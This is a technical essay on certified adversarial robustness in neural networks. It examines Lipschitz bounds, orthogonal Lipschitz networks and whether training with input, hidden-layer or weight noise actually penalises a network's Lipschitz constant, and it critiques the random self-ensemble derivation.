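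For the cut-off score at x = 1, the gradient is zero up to a distance of 0.99, so the local certificate is 0.99, compared with 0.01 for the global one. (The theorem requires a smooth function, so strictly, one must round off the two corners.) In the experiments of Hein and Andriushchenko, the local constants were up to 8 times smaller than those from global bounds. They computed local constants only for kernel methods and networks with one hidden layer, because the computation required grows quickly with more layers.

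Even the local constant can be misleading. Let the classifier decide by the sign of

f(x) = x + 0.01 · sin(1000x)

The function f(x) = x + 0.01 · sin(1000x) stays within 0.01 of x, but its slope, 1 + 10 · cos(1000x), reaches 11. At x = 0.5 the score is about 0.495, so the Lipschitz bound certifies that the sign of f cannot change within a distance of 0.495/11 = 0.045. The attacker actually has to move at least 0.49, because the sign can change only where x is within 0.01 of zero. Using a local Lipschitz constant doesn't help, because the slope returns to 11 about every 0.006.

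Averaging f over Gaussian input noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 cancels the ripples almost perfectly. The largest slope, which is the Lipschitz constant, drops from 11 to about 1, but the distance to the other class hardly changes. The measured Lipschitz constant of a noisy network could likewise fall without the network becoming more robust.

Robustness depends on where the boundary between the classes lies, while the Lipschitz constant is a property of the score that defines the boundary. Brau and colleagues describe the ideal score for two classes as the signed distance from the input to the boundary. Its Lipschitz constant is 1 and its certificate is exact. Every boundary has such a score, even that of a very fragile classifier, where the distances are small.

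### Why the constant of a deep network is hard to know

To use any of these certificates, one needs an upper bound on L. The usual bound comes from the layers. A linear layer Wx + b has as its constant the spectral norm ‖W‖, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector (b cancels when one subtracts two outputs). The common activation ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has constant 1. When one layer feeds another, the first can stretch a difference by at most its own constant, and the second can stretch the result by at most its constant. So for K layers

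L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_K‖

This product is easy to compute but often far larger than the true Lipschitz constant. Suppose W₁ doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and W₂ does the opposite. Both have spectral norm 2, so the bound is 4. Applied in sequence, they return every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. With ten such pairs, the bound exceeds a million and the true constant is still 1. Multiplying the norms amounts to assuming that the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most, all the way through the network.

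The product also ignores what the activations do. A ReLU unit with a negative input does not pass on small changes. Finlay and colleagues note that, because the product neglects this, its gap from the true constant can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Using too large a constant for the activation loosens the bound further. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) confirms that the sigmoid has constant 1/4, where some earlier work had used 1. Over ten sigmoid layers, using 1 inflates the bound by a factor of about a million.

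Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated how much each approximation loosened the robustness guarantee for a small convolutional network. In an ordinary network, their layer-by-layer product bound was about 40 times the steepest gradient they could find anywhere. Replacing that global gradient with the steepest one near each input improved the guarantee by a factor of only 1.13. The smallest perturbation that an attack called DeepFool needed was 1.82 times the size guaranteed by the local gradient. Nearly all the looseness therefore came from the bound on L.

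After Lipschitz-margin training the three factors were 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15, and the median certificate had risen from 0.012 to 1.02. DeepFool's median perturbation against the ordinary network was 0.97. The trained network was therefore provably safe, for half of the inputs, at a distance slightly greater than the one at which the ordinary network typically failed. An adversarially trained network behaved differently. There, the local certificate fell short of DeepFool's perturbation by a factor of more than 2.4, which suggests that local steepness captures less of the robustness that adversarial training produces. (These are estimates, since the gradient searches may have missed steeper places and DeepFool may have missed smaller perturbations.)

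A ReLU network is linear within each region of input space where the same units are active, and its Lipschitz constant L is the largest spectral norm among the matrices of these regions, whose number can be enormous. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, cite proofs that computing L exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can be relied on to do it in reasonable time for large networks. Semidefinite programming gives upper bounds in polynomial time, but it requires a lot of computation.

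Taking the largest gradient norm over the training data is an alternative way to estimate the Lipschitz constant that needs little computation, but Finlay and colleagues warn that it can be a gross underestimate. Claims that noise lowers a network's Lipschitz constant therefore depend on how the constant was measured, since the product bound or the largest gradient on the data can fall while the true constant stays the same.

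### From Euclidean distance to the maximum norm

Rakin et al. and Liu et al. used ℓ∞ attacks in their experiments, whereas the certificate above is Euclidean. Changing each of the d coordinates by ε gives a perturbation of Euclidean length ε√d. A Euclidean certificate of radius r therefore covers ℓ∞ perturbations only up to size r/√d.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 coordinates, so √d is about 55. The certificate of 0.354 therefore covers a change of up to 0.0064, or 1.6/255, in each pixel value. Covering the usual budget of 8/255 requires a Euclidean certificate of 1.74, or a margin of 2.46 when L = 1.

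Tsuzuku and colleagues' median certificate of 1.02 shrank to 0.036 when converted to the maximum (ℓ∞) norm. On the same architecture, a method by Kolter and Wong that works directly with ℓ∞ perturbations had certified robustness to perturbations of 0.1 for more than 94 per cent of examples, though it required much more computation.

The factor of √d is the worst case, which occurs when the gradient is spread evenly over all coordinates. If a score depends on a single pixel, its Euclidean and ℓ∞ constants are equal. Untrained networks come close to the worst case. Dirksen and colleagues show that, for wide ReLU networks with random weights and no bias terms, the Euclidean constant grows as √d and the ℓ∞ constant as d, apart from a small factor that depends on depth, so the ratio is again √d. Training may change this.

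One can also work in the maximum norm throughout. Brau and colleagues state the certificate for a general p-norm as

M / (2^(1/q) · L), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

and L is now the constant in that norm. For p = 2 this is the earlier formula, and for the maximum norm it becomes M/(2L). A linear layer has ℓ∞ constant at most 1 if the absolute weights into each unit sum to at most 1, so a network made of such layers and ReLUs has constant at most 1 as well.

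These networks are surprisingly limited. Suppose an image has d pixels, each either 0 or 1, and the task is to decide whether any pixel is on. The score max(x₁, …, x_d) − ½ solves this task. It has ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant 1 and equals ½ or −½ on every such image, so its certificate is always ½.

A network of weighted sums and ReLUs can't get near the possible certificate of 0.5. Suppose we start from a blank image, switch on each of its d pixels separately, and add up the absolute changes that the d switches cause in a given unit. For an input pixel the total is 1, since only its own switch affects it. A unit in the next layer combines these changes with weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1, and ReLU never enlarges a difference, so that unit's total is also at most 1. The same holds for every later layer and the final score. But the final score has to change sign for each switch.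 Since the d changes total at most 1, at least one is at most 1/d, and either the blank image or that one-pixel image has a certificate of at most 1/(2d). With 3,072 pixels, that is 0.00016.

This argument doesn't apply to units that compute maxima, but most Lipschitz networks don't use them in this way, and their successes have been against perturbations measured in Euclidean distance. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) credits Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing with the best certified results against Euclidean perturbations. For ℓ∞ perturbations, it cites guarantees converted from the Euclidean ones that smoothing provides.

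### Networks built to have constant 1

Since the product bound is so loose for ordinary networks, designers now mostly build networks for which it is tight. The main tool is the orthogonal matrix, which leaves the length of every vector unchanged. Its spectral norm is therefore 1, and it stretches no direction more than another, so the mismatch between successive layers cannot arise.

Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, distinguish two established approaches, dividing each weight matrix by its largest singular value and forcing the matrix to be orthogonal. They add a layer of their own, which subtracts from its input x the vector

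(2/‖W‖²) · Wᵀσ(Wx + b)

where σ is an activation such as ReLU. This amounts to one step of gradient descent on a convex function, and a small enough step of that kind never moves two points further apart. The layer therefore has constant at most 1 whatever values W takes.

Certifying a prediction takes little computation for a network with a known Lipschitz bound, because the margin comes from a single run. Meunier and colleagues note that randomised smoothing often needs hundreds of runs to classify one image with a useful guarantee. Its guarantee also holds only with high probability.

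Lipschitz constraints have reduced accuracy. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that Lipschitz networks often fail to fit even small data sets such as CIFAR-100 and do markedly worse on ImageNet. Most have had at most 32 million parameters, and making them larger soon stopped helping. Transformers, the usual way to scale up, cannot be used directly because their attention layers lack a simple Lipschitz bound.

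Hu and colleagues designed LipNeXt to remove this limit. An ordinary gradient step would make an orthogonal matrix non-orthogonal, so they instead multiply the matrix at each step by an approximate rotation and correct the small accumulated errors once per epoch. They also give up convolutions, the sliding filters of most image networks. They prove that a filter on a single channel, with the image wrapped around at its edges, preserves all distances only if it has a single non-zero entry of 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign, so LipNeXt uses plain shifts to combine information from neighbouring positions.

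Hu and colleagues report the best clean and certified accuracy to date on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Their ImageNet models, with one to two billion parameters, improved certified accuracy over earlier Lipschitz networks by up to 8 per cent at a Euclidean radius of 1, and the gains had not levelled off as the models grew. This is strong evidence that large models can be trained under tight Lipschitz control. The results apply only to Euclidean distance, though, and for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels a Euclidean radius of 1 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of just 0.0026, less than one step on the 0–255 scale.

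### Normalisation layers and growth with depth

Orthogonal weights keep the Lipschitz constant at 1 only if the other layers do not increase it. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, prove that batch normalisation can destroy this guarantee. Their input is a matrix with one row for each example in a batch and one column for each feature. After every linear layer, the network divides each column by its length.

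Normalising a column of length 0.5 to length 1 doubles any small difference at right angles to it. If ten layers in a row did this to the same difference, it would grow by a factor of 1,024, even though no weight matrix had stretched anything. Soleymani and colleagues show that for every depth m, some choice of orthogonal weights gives the network a Lipschitz constant of at least C · e^(γm), where C and γ are positive and do not depend on m. The activations in this construction are linear, so all the growth comes from the normalisation and its interaction with the weights.

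Their proof uses two exponentially close inputs, one with linearly dependent columns and one whose columns are only just independent. Linear layers and column scaling can't make dependent columns independent, so the first input's columns stay dependent through every layer. The weights gradually make the second input's columns far from dependent. The two outputs end up a fixed distance apart, however close the inputs were.

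The huge constant is harmful here, unlike in the case of the rippled score. Soleymani and colleagues add a linear classifier on top of the same network and obtain an input whose class changes under an exponentially small perturbation, even though its margin does not shrink with depth.

The theorem applies only to normalisation that uses the statistics of the current batch, as networks do during training. At prediction time, batch normalisation usually uses stored averages. Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that it is then a fixed linear map that multiplies each feature by a known number. The ordinary product bound therefore covers it. The theorem also relies on specially chosen weights, and the proof does not imply that training would find them.

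Soleymani and colleagues tested a related prediction on a trained 56-layer network with batch normalisation, using CIFAR-10. Noise added independently to each pixel, row or column reduced accuracy much more than noise of the same energy that altered only the image's singular values and so left its main directions intact. This agrees with their account, but a network that was sensitive to fine-grained noise for some other reason would show the same result.

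Their numerical check of the growth may matter more for stochastic networks. For the constructed pair of inputs, the ratio of output change to input change grew exponentially with depth. For random pairs of nearby inputs in the same network, both the median ratio and the 95th percentile stayed almost flat. Random noise added to the inputs of such a network during training would be very unlikely to point in the direction that produces the exponential growth.

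## How training noise penalises sensitivity to the input

For linear models, the first premise of the Lipschitz argument, that training noise adds a penalty to the loss, has a short and exact proof. Let a model predict w·x for a target y, with loss (w·x − y)². Add Gaussian noise ξ to the input, independent across coordinates and with variance σ² in each. The error of the prediction changes from w·x − y to w·x − y + w·ξ, and the average of its square over the noise is

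E[(w·(x + ξ) − y)²] = (w·x − y)² + σ² · |w|²

The cross term vanishes because the noise has mean zero, and σ² · |w|² is the variance of w·ξ. With w = (3, 4) and σ = 0.1, the noise adds 0.25 to the loss, whatever the input and target are.

The length of w is this model's Lipschitz constant in Euclidean distance, so the noise penalises the square of that constant. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, uses the same penalty. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, point out that the equivalence is exact for linear regression, so it holds even when the noise is strong.

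The penalty's effect on the model depends on the size of the noise relative to the data. Suppose the model has a single feature with mean square v, and the ideal weight is 1. Training with noise of variance σ² gives a weight of v/(v + σ²). With σ = 0.1, the weight is 0.99 if v = 1 but only about 0.01 if v = 0.0001. Noise barely changes the weights on large features and shrinks the weights on features much smaller than the noise to nearly zero. This is promising for robustness because an attacker can overwhelm small features with a small perturbation.

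### The second-order expansion

For a network that is not linear, the second-order Taylor expansion used earlier for noisy weights also works for noisy inputs. Write ℓ(x) for the loss on one training example as a function of its input, and H for the Hessian of ℓ, this time with respect to the input. The first-order term again averages to zero. In the second-order term, ½ · ξᵀHξ, the products of different noise coordinates average to zero and each squared coordinate averages to σ², so for small noise

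E[ℓ(x + ξ)] ≈ ℓ(x) + (σ²/2) · tr(H)

Now let f be the network's output and take the loss ½(f − y)². Differentiating twice with respect to each input coordinate and adding up the results gives

tr(H) = |∇f|² + (f − y) · Δf

where Δf is the sum of the second derivatives of f along the coordinates. The squared gradient |∇f|² measures how sensitive the output is to the input. (With several outputs, it becomes the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian, the matrix of all first derivatives.) The product (f − y) · Δf depends on the residual, which is the amount by which the output misses its target, and on the curvature of the network.

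*On approximating dropout noise injection* (2019) credits Webb with deriving this expansion in 1993. Bishop's *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (1995) added a reason to drop the curvature product.

The product of the residual and the second derivative can be negative. For example, if f(x) = 5x² and the target is 1, then at x = 0 the slope is zero, the residual is −1 and the second derivative is 10. With σ = 0.1, the formula adds 0.005 · (−10) = −0.05 to the loss. Noise moves the output towards the target, which lowers the average loss from 0.5 to about 0.45. At such a point, training with noise favours more curvature. Bishop warns that a penalty containing this product has no lower bound and is unsuitable for direct minimisation.

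His argument for dropping the curvature product relies on squared loss. Without noise, the output that minimises this loss at each input is the average of the targets there. With noise, the best output differs from that average by an amount of order σ². The averaged residual is therefore of order σ², and since the curvature product already has a factor of σ², its contribution is of order σ⁴. Individual residuals can still be large. If 80 per cent of the targets at some input are 1 and the rest are 0, the best output without noise is 0.8, and the residuals of −0.2 and 0.8 cancel on average.

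At the minimum, then, training with weak input noise gives the same network as training without noise on the loss plus

(σ²/2) · (average of |∇f|² over the data)

This is a Tikhonov regulariser, a classical penalty on squared derivatives. (Bishop prints the curvature product with a spurious factor of ½, which does no harm because the product drops out.)

In Bishop's analysis, the product of the residual and the curvature vanishes in the limit of a very large data set, where every input has an average target, provided the network is flexible enough to represent those averages and training has reached the minimum. An image data set usually contains each image once, with one label. A network that fits every label exactly has no residuals, so the product still vanishes, but for a different reason. When training stops early, as it does for the best adversarially trained networks, the network has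 neither reached the minimum nor fitted every label exactly, so the product need not vanish.

ReLU networks raise a separate problem because their second derivatives are zero except at the kinks, where they don't exist. For f(x) = max(0, x) at x = −0.05, the slope and the curvature are both zero, so the formula predicts no effect from the noise. But with σ = 0.1, about 31 per cent of the noisy copies are above zero, where the function slopes upward, so the noise does change the average output.

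Bishop also shows that, when the noise is weak, noisy training can be replaced by minimising the penalised loss directly, or by training without noise and then correcting the weights with an explicit formula. This equivalence can be tested, because if the penalty accounts for the effect of the noise, a network trained on the penalised loss without noise should behave like one trained with noise.

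### Noise in the hidden layers

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, ran that test, after extending the derivation to networks that receive fresh Gaussian noise at the input and at every hidden layer. Let σₖ be the standard deviation of the noise at layer k, where k = 0 is the input, and let Jₖ be the Jacobian of the network's outputs with respect to the activations of layer k. A small noise vector εₖ at that layer reaches the outputs as approximately Jₖεₖ. Expanding the loss around the noise-free outputs and averaging gives the penalty

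R = ½ · Σₖ σₖ² · tr(JₖᵀH_out Jₖ)

where H_out is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs. For the squared loss, H_out is the identity matrix, and R is half the sum of all squared entries of the Jacobians, weighted by the noise variances. Camuto and colleagues move everything else into a remainder, which contains the residual-times-curvature products, the interactions between noise at different layers and the higher powers of the noise.

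Only J₀ measures sensitivity to the input. The other Jacobians start from a hidden layer, and they can shrink without the network becoming less sensitive to its input. For example, in a two-layer linear network with output v·(Wx), multiplying W by 10 and dividing v by 10 leaves the output unchanged for every input, so J₀ is unchanged too. But the Jacobian from the hidden layer shrinks to a tenth of its size, and its penalty to a hundredth. The hidden activations are now ten times larger, so the same noise has less effect on the output. The same rescaling works with ReLU units. Additive noise in the hidden layers alone therefore need not reduce the Lipschitz constant.

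Camuto and colleagues argue that shrinking Jₖ should shrink J₀, because the norm of J₀ is at most the norm of Jₖ times the norm of the derivative of layer k with respect to the input. The inequality is true, but it doesn't guarantee a smaller J₀, because that derivative can grow as Jₖ shrinks, as the rescaled network shows. In their experiments, however, noise at all layers reduced J₀ more than noise at the input alone, in networks with two hidden layers trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

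The penalty also affects some layers more than others. By the chain rule, the derivative of layer k with respect to the layer before it is a factor in each of J₀ through Jₖ₋₁, so it enters k terms of R. Layers near the output should therefore become the least sensitive. Camuto and colleagues found this ordering in six-layer ReLU networks trained with noise, but not in the same networks trained without it.

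The training task was to fit a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. A wave sin(2πrx) has a mean squared slope of 2π²r², so training noise penalises the wave with frequency 50 a hundred times as much as the one with frequency 5. The networks trained with noise of variance 0.1 did learn functions with weaker high frequencies.

To find out how much the remainder matters, Camuto and colleagues estimated it by averaging over 1,000 noise draws. They used six-layer networks with 256 units per layer, and noise variances from 0.1 to 4. R exceeded the remainder in all 250 random initialisations, both on CIFAR-10 and on a small data set of house prices, and stayed larger for the first 100 training steps. The theory is most likely to hold in this period, because a wide network behaves almost linearly early in training.

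As a harder test, Camuto and colleagues replaced the noise with R. They trained convolutional and fully connected networks on SVHN with noise of variance 0.1, with R and no noise, and with neither. The test loss of the networks trained with R followed that of the noisy networks almost exactly and differed clearly from that of the networks trained with neither. In a smaller network, the trace of the Hessian with respect to the weights, a rough marker of training progress, also changed in nearly the same way with R as with noise.

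They then added Gaussian noise of increasing strength to test images from CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Accuracy fell most slowly for the networks trained with noise at all layers and for those trained on R. Since the networks trained on R were trained without noise, their stability must have come from the weights. For small networks, this is good evidence that training noise works through the penalty. But these tests measured stability under random corruption, not under perturbations chosen by an attacker.

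### Cross-entropy and confident predictions

Classifiers rarely use squared loss. With cross-entropy, the penalty includes a factor that depends on the network's confidence, which changes what training with noise encourages.

For two classes, let the model assign the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−a)) to class 1, where a = w·x is a linear score, or logit. The second derivative of the loss with respect to a is p(1 − p), whichever label is correct. The noise changes a by w·ξ, which has variance σ²·|w|², so the penalty is

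(σ²/2) · p(1 − p) · |w|²

With σ = 0.1 and |w| = 10, the penalty is 0.125 at p = 0.5 and 0.005 at p = 0.99. It is 25 times smaller at p = 0.99, even though the model is equally steep in both cases.

Bishop's paper already contains this result in another form. His cross-entropy penalty is the squared gradient of the probability p, divided by p(1 − p). The gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit, so the penalty equals p(1 − p) times the squared gradient of the logit.

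Wager and colleagues found that, for logistic regression, the approximation tends to overestimate the true penalty near p = 0.5 and underestimate it for very confident predictions. In the example, exact averages over the noise are about 0.113 and 0.006, so the penalty does fade as predictions become more confident, and the approximation only slightly exaggerates this. On a text-classification task, the approximation to the penalty from dropout, another form of noise, was accurate through most of training and became slightly less so once predictions were highly confident.

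They conclude that the noise penalty is smaller when weights are small and when predictions are confident. These two effects conflict, because larger weights make predictions more confident. Take an input at distance 1 from the boundary between the classes, with σ = 0.1. If |w| = 2, the logit is 2 and the penalty is 0.0021. Multiplying w by 5 leaves the boundary unchanged but raises the logit to 10, and the penalty drops to 0.00002. The steeper model has five times the Lipschitz constant but about a hundredth of the penalty. A certificate based on the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant would be the same for both models.

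The second-order formula greatly underestimates the penalty for inputs close to the boundary. Suppose the distance is 0.1, one standard deviation of the noise, and |w| = 100, so that the logit is again 10. The formula gives a penalty of 0.002. But about 16 per cent of the noisy copies fall on the wrong side, where a model this steep is confidently wrong, and the average loss rises by about 0.87. The noise therefore does push the boundary away from the training points.

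This push weakens quickly with distance from the boundary. With noise of σ = 0.1, only about 3 noisy copies in 100,000 cross a boundary 0.4 away, which is four standard deviations. An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image a Euclidean distance of 1.74. The noise has almost no effect at that distance, at least on a linear model.

With more than two classes, let gᵢ be the gradient of the score of class i. The full penalty for input noise is σ²/2 times the variance of these gradients, with each class i weighted by its predicted probability pᵢ. For two classes, that variance is p(1 − p) · |g₁ − g₂|². An attacker exploits the difference g₁ − g₂ because it is, up to sign, the gradient of the margin.

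Camuto and colleagues simplify this to the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) · |gᵢ|², dropping the products between different classes. If two scores always change by the same amount, the margin between them stays fixed and the full penalty is zero, but the simplified penalty is positive. If they move in opposite directions at the same rate, the simplified penalty is half the full one. Camuto and colleagues found that the dropped products were small in shallow trained networks, but this was less clear at the input, which is the layer that matters for attacks.

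Wei, Kakade and Ma, in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout* (2020), tested whether dropout noise can be treated as a plain penalty on the Jacobian, ignoring the confidence factor. In a language model trained on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, they replaced the loss Hessian in their penalty with the identity matrix, so that every output counted equally regardless of confidence. Even after thorough tuning, this simplified penalty performed about as well as ordinary weight decay and much worse than dropout. The loss Hessian was therefore essential to the benefit, at least for generalisation in that model.

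### Dropout and noisy weights

Dropout multiplies activations by random factors instead of adding random amounts to them. If it sets each feature to zero with probability δ, and divides the surviving features by 1 − δ to keep the average unchanged, then for a linear model with squared loss it adds

δ/(1 − δ) · Σⱼ wⱼ² · xⱼ²

With δ = ½, the factor in front is 1. The penalty now applies to each weight only on examples where its feature is active. Under cross-entropy, the same sum has the factor p(1 − p)/2, so this penalty also shrinks as the model becomes more confident.

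Wager and colleagues show that dropout suits features that are rare but informative. Their simulation had 50 useful features, each active 4 per cent of the time, and 1,000 useless features that were always active. They trained the model on 75 examples. On test examples with some useful feature active, dropout reached 73 per cent accuracy, compared with 66 per cent for a penalty on the squared weights.

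Dropout's light penalty on the weights of rarely active features helps generalisation but could harm robustness. Suppose a pixel is dark in nearly every training image and bright in a few images of one class. Dropout permits a large weight on it because xⱼ² is almost always zero. An attacker can brighten that pixel in any image, which changes the score in proportion to the weight. Additive input noise would have penalised the weight on every uncertain example, whether the pixel was bright or dark.

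Multiplicative noise has an advantage in the hidden layers, however, because a network can't reduce the penalty by enlarging its activations. Camuto and colleagues treat multiplicative noise as additive noise whose standard deviation is proportional to the activation. If a network multiplies its hidden activations by 10 and divides the following weights by 10, the noise also grows tenfold and the penalty stays the same.

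Adding noise to the weights of a linear model can increase its Lipschitz constant. Gaussian noise u changes the output by u·x, which has variance σ²·|x|². With squared loss, the added penalty is σ²·|x|², which does not depend on w, so it raises the loss without changing which weights minimise it. With cross-entropy, the second-order penalty is (σ²/2) · p(1 − p) · |x|², which training can lower only by making predictions more confident. That usually requires larger weights, which give a larger Lipschitz constant.

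If the noise on each weight is proportional to the weight itself, the penalty becomes σ² · Σⱼ wⱼ²xⱼ², the same as for dropout with δ/(1 − δ) = σ². In a deep network, additive noise in one layer's weights disturbs each unit they feed in proportion to the length of the incoming activation vector. The noise therefore penalises the sensitivity of the outputs to those units, multiplied by the squared length of that vector. Neither factor is the input gradient, so arguments that extend Bishop's result from noisy inputs to noisy weights need an extra step. Rakin and colleagues' appeal to regularisation seems to be an argument of this kind.

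### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and updates a hidden state as it goes. Lim, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Recurrent Neural Networks*, add noise at every update during training and can switch it off for prediction. They allow additive noise, multiplicative noise or a mixture of both. For noise of small strength ε, they prove that the average loss exceeds the noise-free loss by

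(ε²/2) · (Q + R) + terms of order ε³

The term R has the same form as the penalty for hidden layers. For each time step, it contains the product of the Jacobians between that step's state and the final state, multiplied by the Hessian of the loss. If every update stretches a disturbance by a factor of 1.1, noise from the beginning of a 50-step sequence grows about 117-fold, and its contribution to R grows nearly 14,000-fold. If each update instead shrinks disturbances to 0.9 of their size, the same noise falls to about half a per cent of its original strength. The penalty therefore strongly favours stable dynamics.

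Like Bishop's curvature product, Q contains second derivatives, here those of the update, and can be negative. Lim and colleagues use a different argument to ignore it. Their network approximates a continuous-time process, and as the time step Δ shrinks, the bound on Q falls in proportion to Δ² while the bound on R falls only in proportion to Δ, so Q becomes negligible relative to R when the step is small enough. The proof requires smooth updates, which excludes ReLU, but Lim and colleagues consider this a minor loss because recurrent networks seldom use it.

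They report that networks trained this way are more robust to various input perturbations than other recurrent models and have competitive accuracy on clean data. As with Jin and colleagues' method, any gain that remains without noise at prediction time must come from the trained weights.

### Noise in the gradients

This section has so far covered only the noise's effect on the average loss. But the gradient used in training also fluctuates around its average, because each step uses a random batch of examples, and noise in the inputs, activations or weights makes it fluctuate more. Luo and colleagues call the evolution of the Lipschitz constant during training an open problem.

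Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, models how the Lipschitz constant changes during training with a stochastic differential equation for the product of the layers' spectral norms, the usual upper bound on the constant. In this model, the average gradient can move the bound up or down, but the fluctuations around it add a term that is never negative. This is because random changes to the weights tend to increase spectral norms, just as they tend to increase the length of a vector. For example, adding either (0, 0.1) or (0, −0.1) to the weight vector (1, 0) increases its length from 1 to √1.01, about 1.005, even though the two additions average to zero.

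In Luo's experiments, this contribution was typically about a tenth the size of the average gradient's effect, but it accumulated. The bound for a five-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 without regularisation was still growing after 1,766 epochs.

Luo nevertheless presents gradient noise as a regulariser of the Lipschitz constant. The supporting experiment trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with each gradient multiplied by √ρ and random noise multiplied by √(1 − ρ). The bound on the constant fell as ρ decreased. But one of the three noise conditions used no noise, and the analysis treats the contribution of the added noise as negligible. That leaves the shrinking of the gradients, which means the network moves less far from its starting point in the same number of steps. The experiment is therefore no evidence that gradient noise lowers the constant,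 and Luo's own equation suggests that noise raises it slightly.

### An average over the training points

Bishop's result, applied to n training examples and squared loss, gives the penalty

(σ²/2) · (1/n) · Σᵢ |∇f(xᵢ)|²

For other losses and for noise in hidden layers, the squared derivatives have the weights described above. In every case, the penalty is an average of squared sensitivities evaluated at the training points.

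According to Finlay and colleagues, training with noise controls the mean square of the gradient's length, one-step adversarial training controls its mean length, and the Lipschitz constant is its maximum length over the whole domain. Suppose the gradient has length 1 at 99 of 100 training points and length 10 at the last. Its mean square is 1.99, the same as if its length were about 1.41 at every point. The penalty is therefore the same in both cases, although the largest gradient is about seven times as large in the first.

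A small penalty therefore guarantees little, even at the training points. With 50,000 examples and a mean squared gradient length of 2, a single gradient could have length 316. Between the training points, the formula doesn't limit the gradient at all. Camuto and colleagues infer from a smaller J₀ that the boundary between classes is further away, but their first-order version of the margin certificate uses the gradient only at the data point, so a steep region nearby would invalidate the inference.

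Real noise moves each training image some distance from its original position, but in high dimensions it samples very few of the possible directions. Suppose the network is steep only in directions whose cosine with some fixed direction is at least 0.1. For images with 3,072 coordinates, fewer than one random direction in four million meets that condition. A training run of 200 epochs draws noise for each image only 200 times, so it would almost certainly never sample the steep region around a given image, and the loss would not penalise that steepness.

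## The claim that noise layers amount to a Lipschitz penalty

Training noise penalises a network's squared derivatives at its training points. In the paper that introduced random self-ensemble, Liu and colleagues made the stronger claim that training with noise layers is "equivalent to training the original model with an extra regularization of Lipschitz constant". Their derivation contains an error. Two of them, Xuanqing Liu and Cho-Jui Hsieh, later developed a different argument with other colleagues, in which noise makes a perturbation shrink as it passes through the layers. This argument is about a kind of stability that does not require a small Lipschitz constant.

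### Random self-ensemble

A noise layer adds a fresh Gaussian vector to its input. Liu and colleagues placed one before every convolution of an ordinary image network. For the 16-layer network VGG16 on CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1, they used noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the image and 0.1 at later layers.

Each training step draws the noise once, computes the gradient with that noise and updates the weights. To classify an image, the network runs several times with fresh noise each time and adds up the class probabilities. About ten runs were enough, although the main experiments used 50. The runs act as an ensemble of networks that share one set of weights, so it takes no extra memory.

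Training evaluates the loss on single draws, while prediction uses an average over draws. Jensen's inequality connects the two. Let p be the probability that the network gives the true class on one draw. Because −log is a convex function,

E[−log p] ≥ −log E[p]

If p is 0.9 on half the draws and 0.1 on the rest, the left side is 1.20 and the right side is 0.69. Training lowers the left side, which is an upper bound on the loss of the averaged prediction. This step is sound and helps explain why the network stays accurate on clean images despite the noise, but it has no bearing on attacks.

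### From the noisy loss to the Lipschitz constant

In the Lipschitz argument, the loss ℓ is a function of the input, with the true label fixed. A bound on L, the Lipschitz constant of this loss and not of the class scores, would be useful. When a network misclassifies an input, some other class is at least as probable as the true one, so the true class has a probability of at most ½ and the cross-entropy loss is at least log 2, or 0.693. If ℓ(x) is below 0.693, then no perturbation shorter than (0.693 − ℓ(x))/L can change the class. This needs no separate assumption about the margin.

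Liu and colleagues then collect the noise from all layers into one vector with d coordinates and expand the loss around zero noise. As with input noise alone, the average loss rises by about (σ²/2) · tr(H), where H is now the Hessian of the loss with respect to all the noise coordinates. They assume that the loss is convex, so that H has no negative eigenvalues. For such a matrix,

(largest entry of H) ≤ tr(H) ≤ d · (largest entry of H)

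Finally, they put L where the trace was:

noisy loss ≃ noiseless loss + (σ²/2) · L

The expansion requires weak noise, and Liu and colleagues justify it by calling σ² very small. But with σ = 0.2 on 3,072 pixel coordinates, the noise vector typically has a length of about 11, whereas an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move the image by at most 1.74. Over a distance of 11, the loss may change in ways that can't be predicted from its derivatives at the starting point, especially in a ReLU network, where the scores bend only at the kinks.

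The convexity assumption looks worse than it is. If the loss were convex over the whole input space for both labels of a two-class problem, the region assigned to each class would be convex. Two convex regions that together fill the space can only meet along a flat boundary, so the network could separate the classes no better than a linear model does. However, the derivation only needs H to have no negative eigenvalues at zero noise. A ReLU network satisfies this wherever H exists, because its scores are locally linear in the noise and cross-entropy is convex in the scores. (Batch normalisation can break this during training, when it uses the statistics of the current batch.)

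The factor d is a bigger problem. It is 3,072 for the image noise alone, so the trace could be anywhere from 1 to 3,072 times the largest entry.

The argument fails at the last step, because H measures how fast the slope of the loss changes, not how steep the loss is. A change of units shows the mistake. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1. The noise variance σ² is then 255² times larger and the entries of H for the image noise are 255² times smaller, so their contribution to σ² · tr(H) is unchanged. But L is only 255 times smaller, so σ² · L is 255 times larger, even though the network and the noise are effectively the same.

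### Where the loss is steep and where it bends

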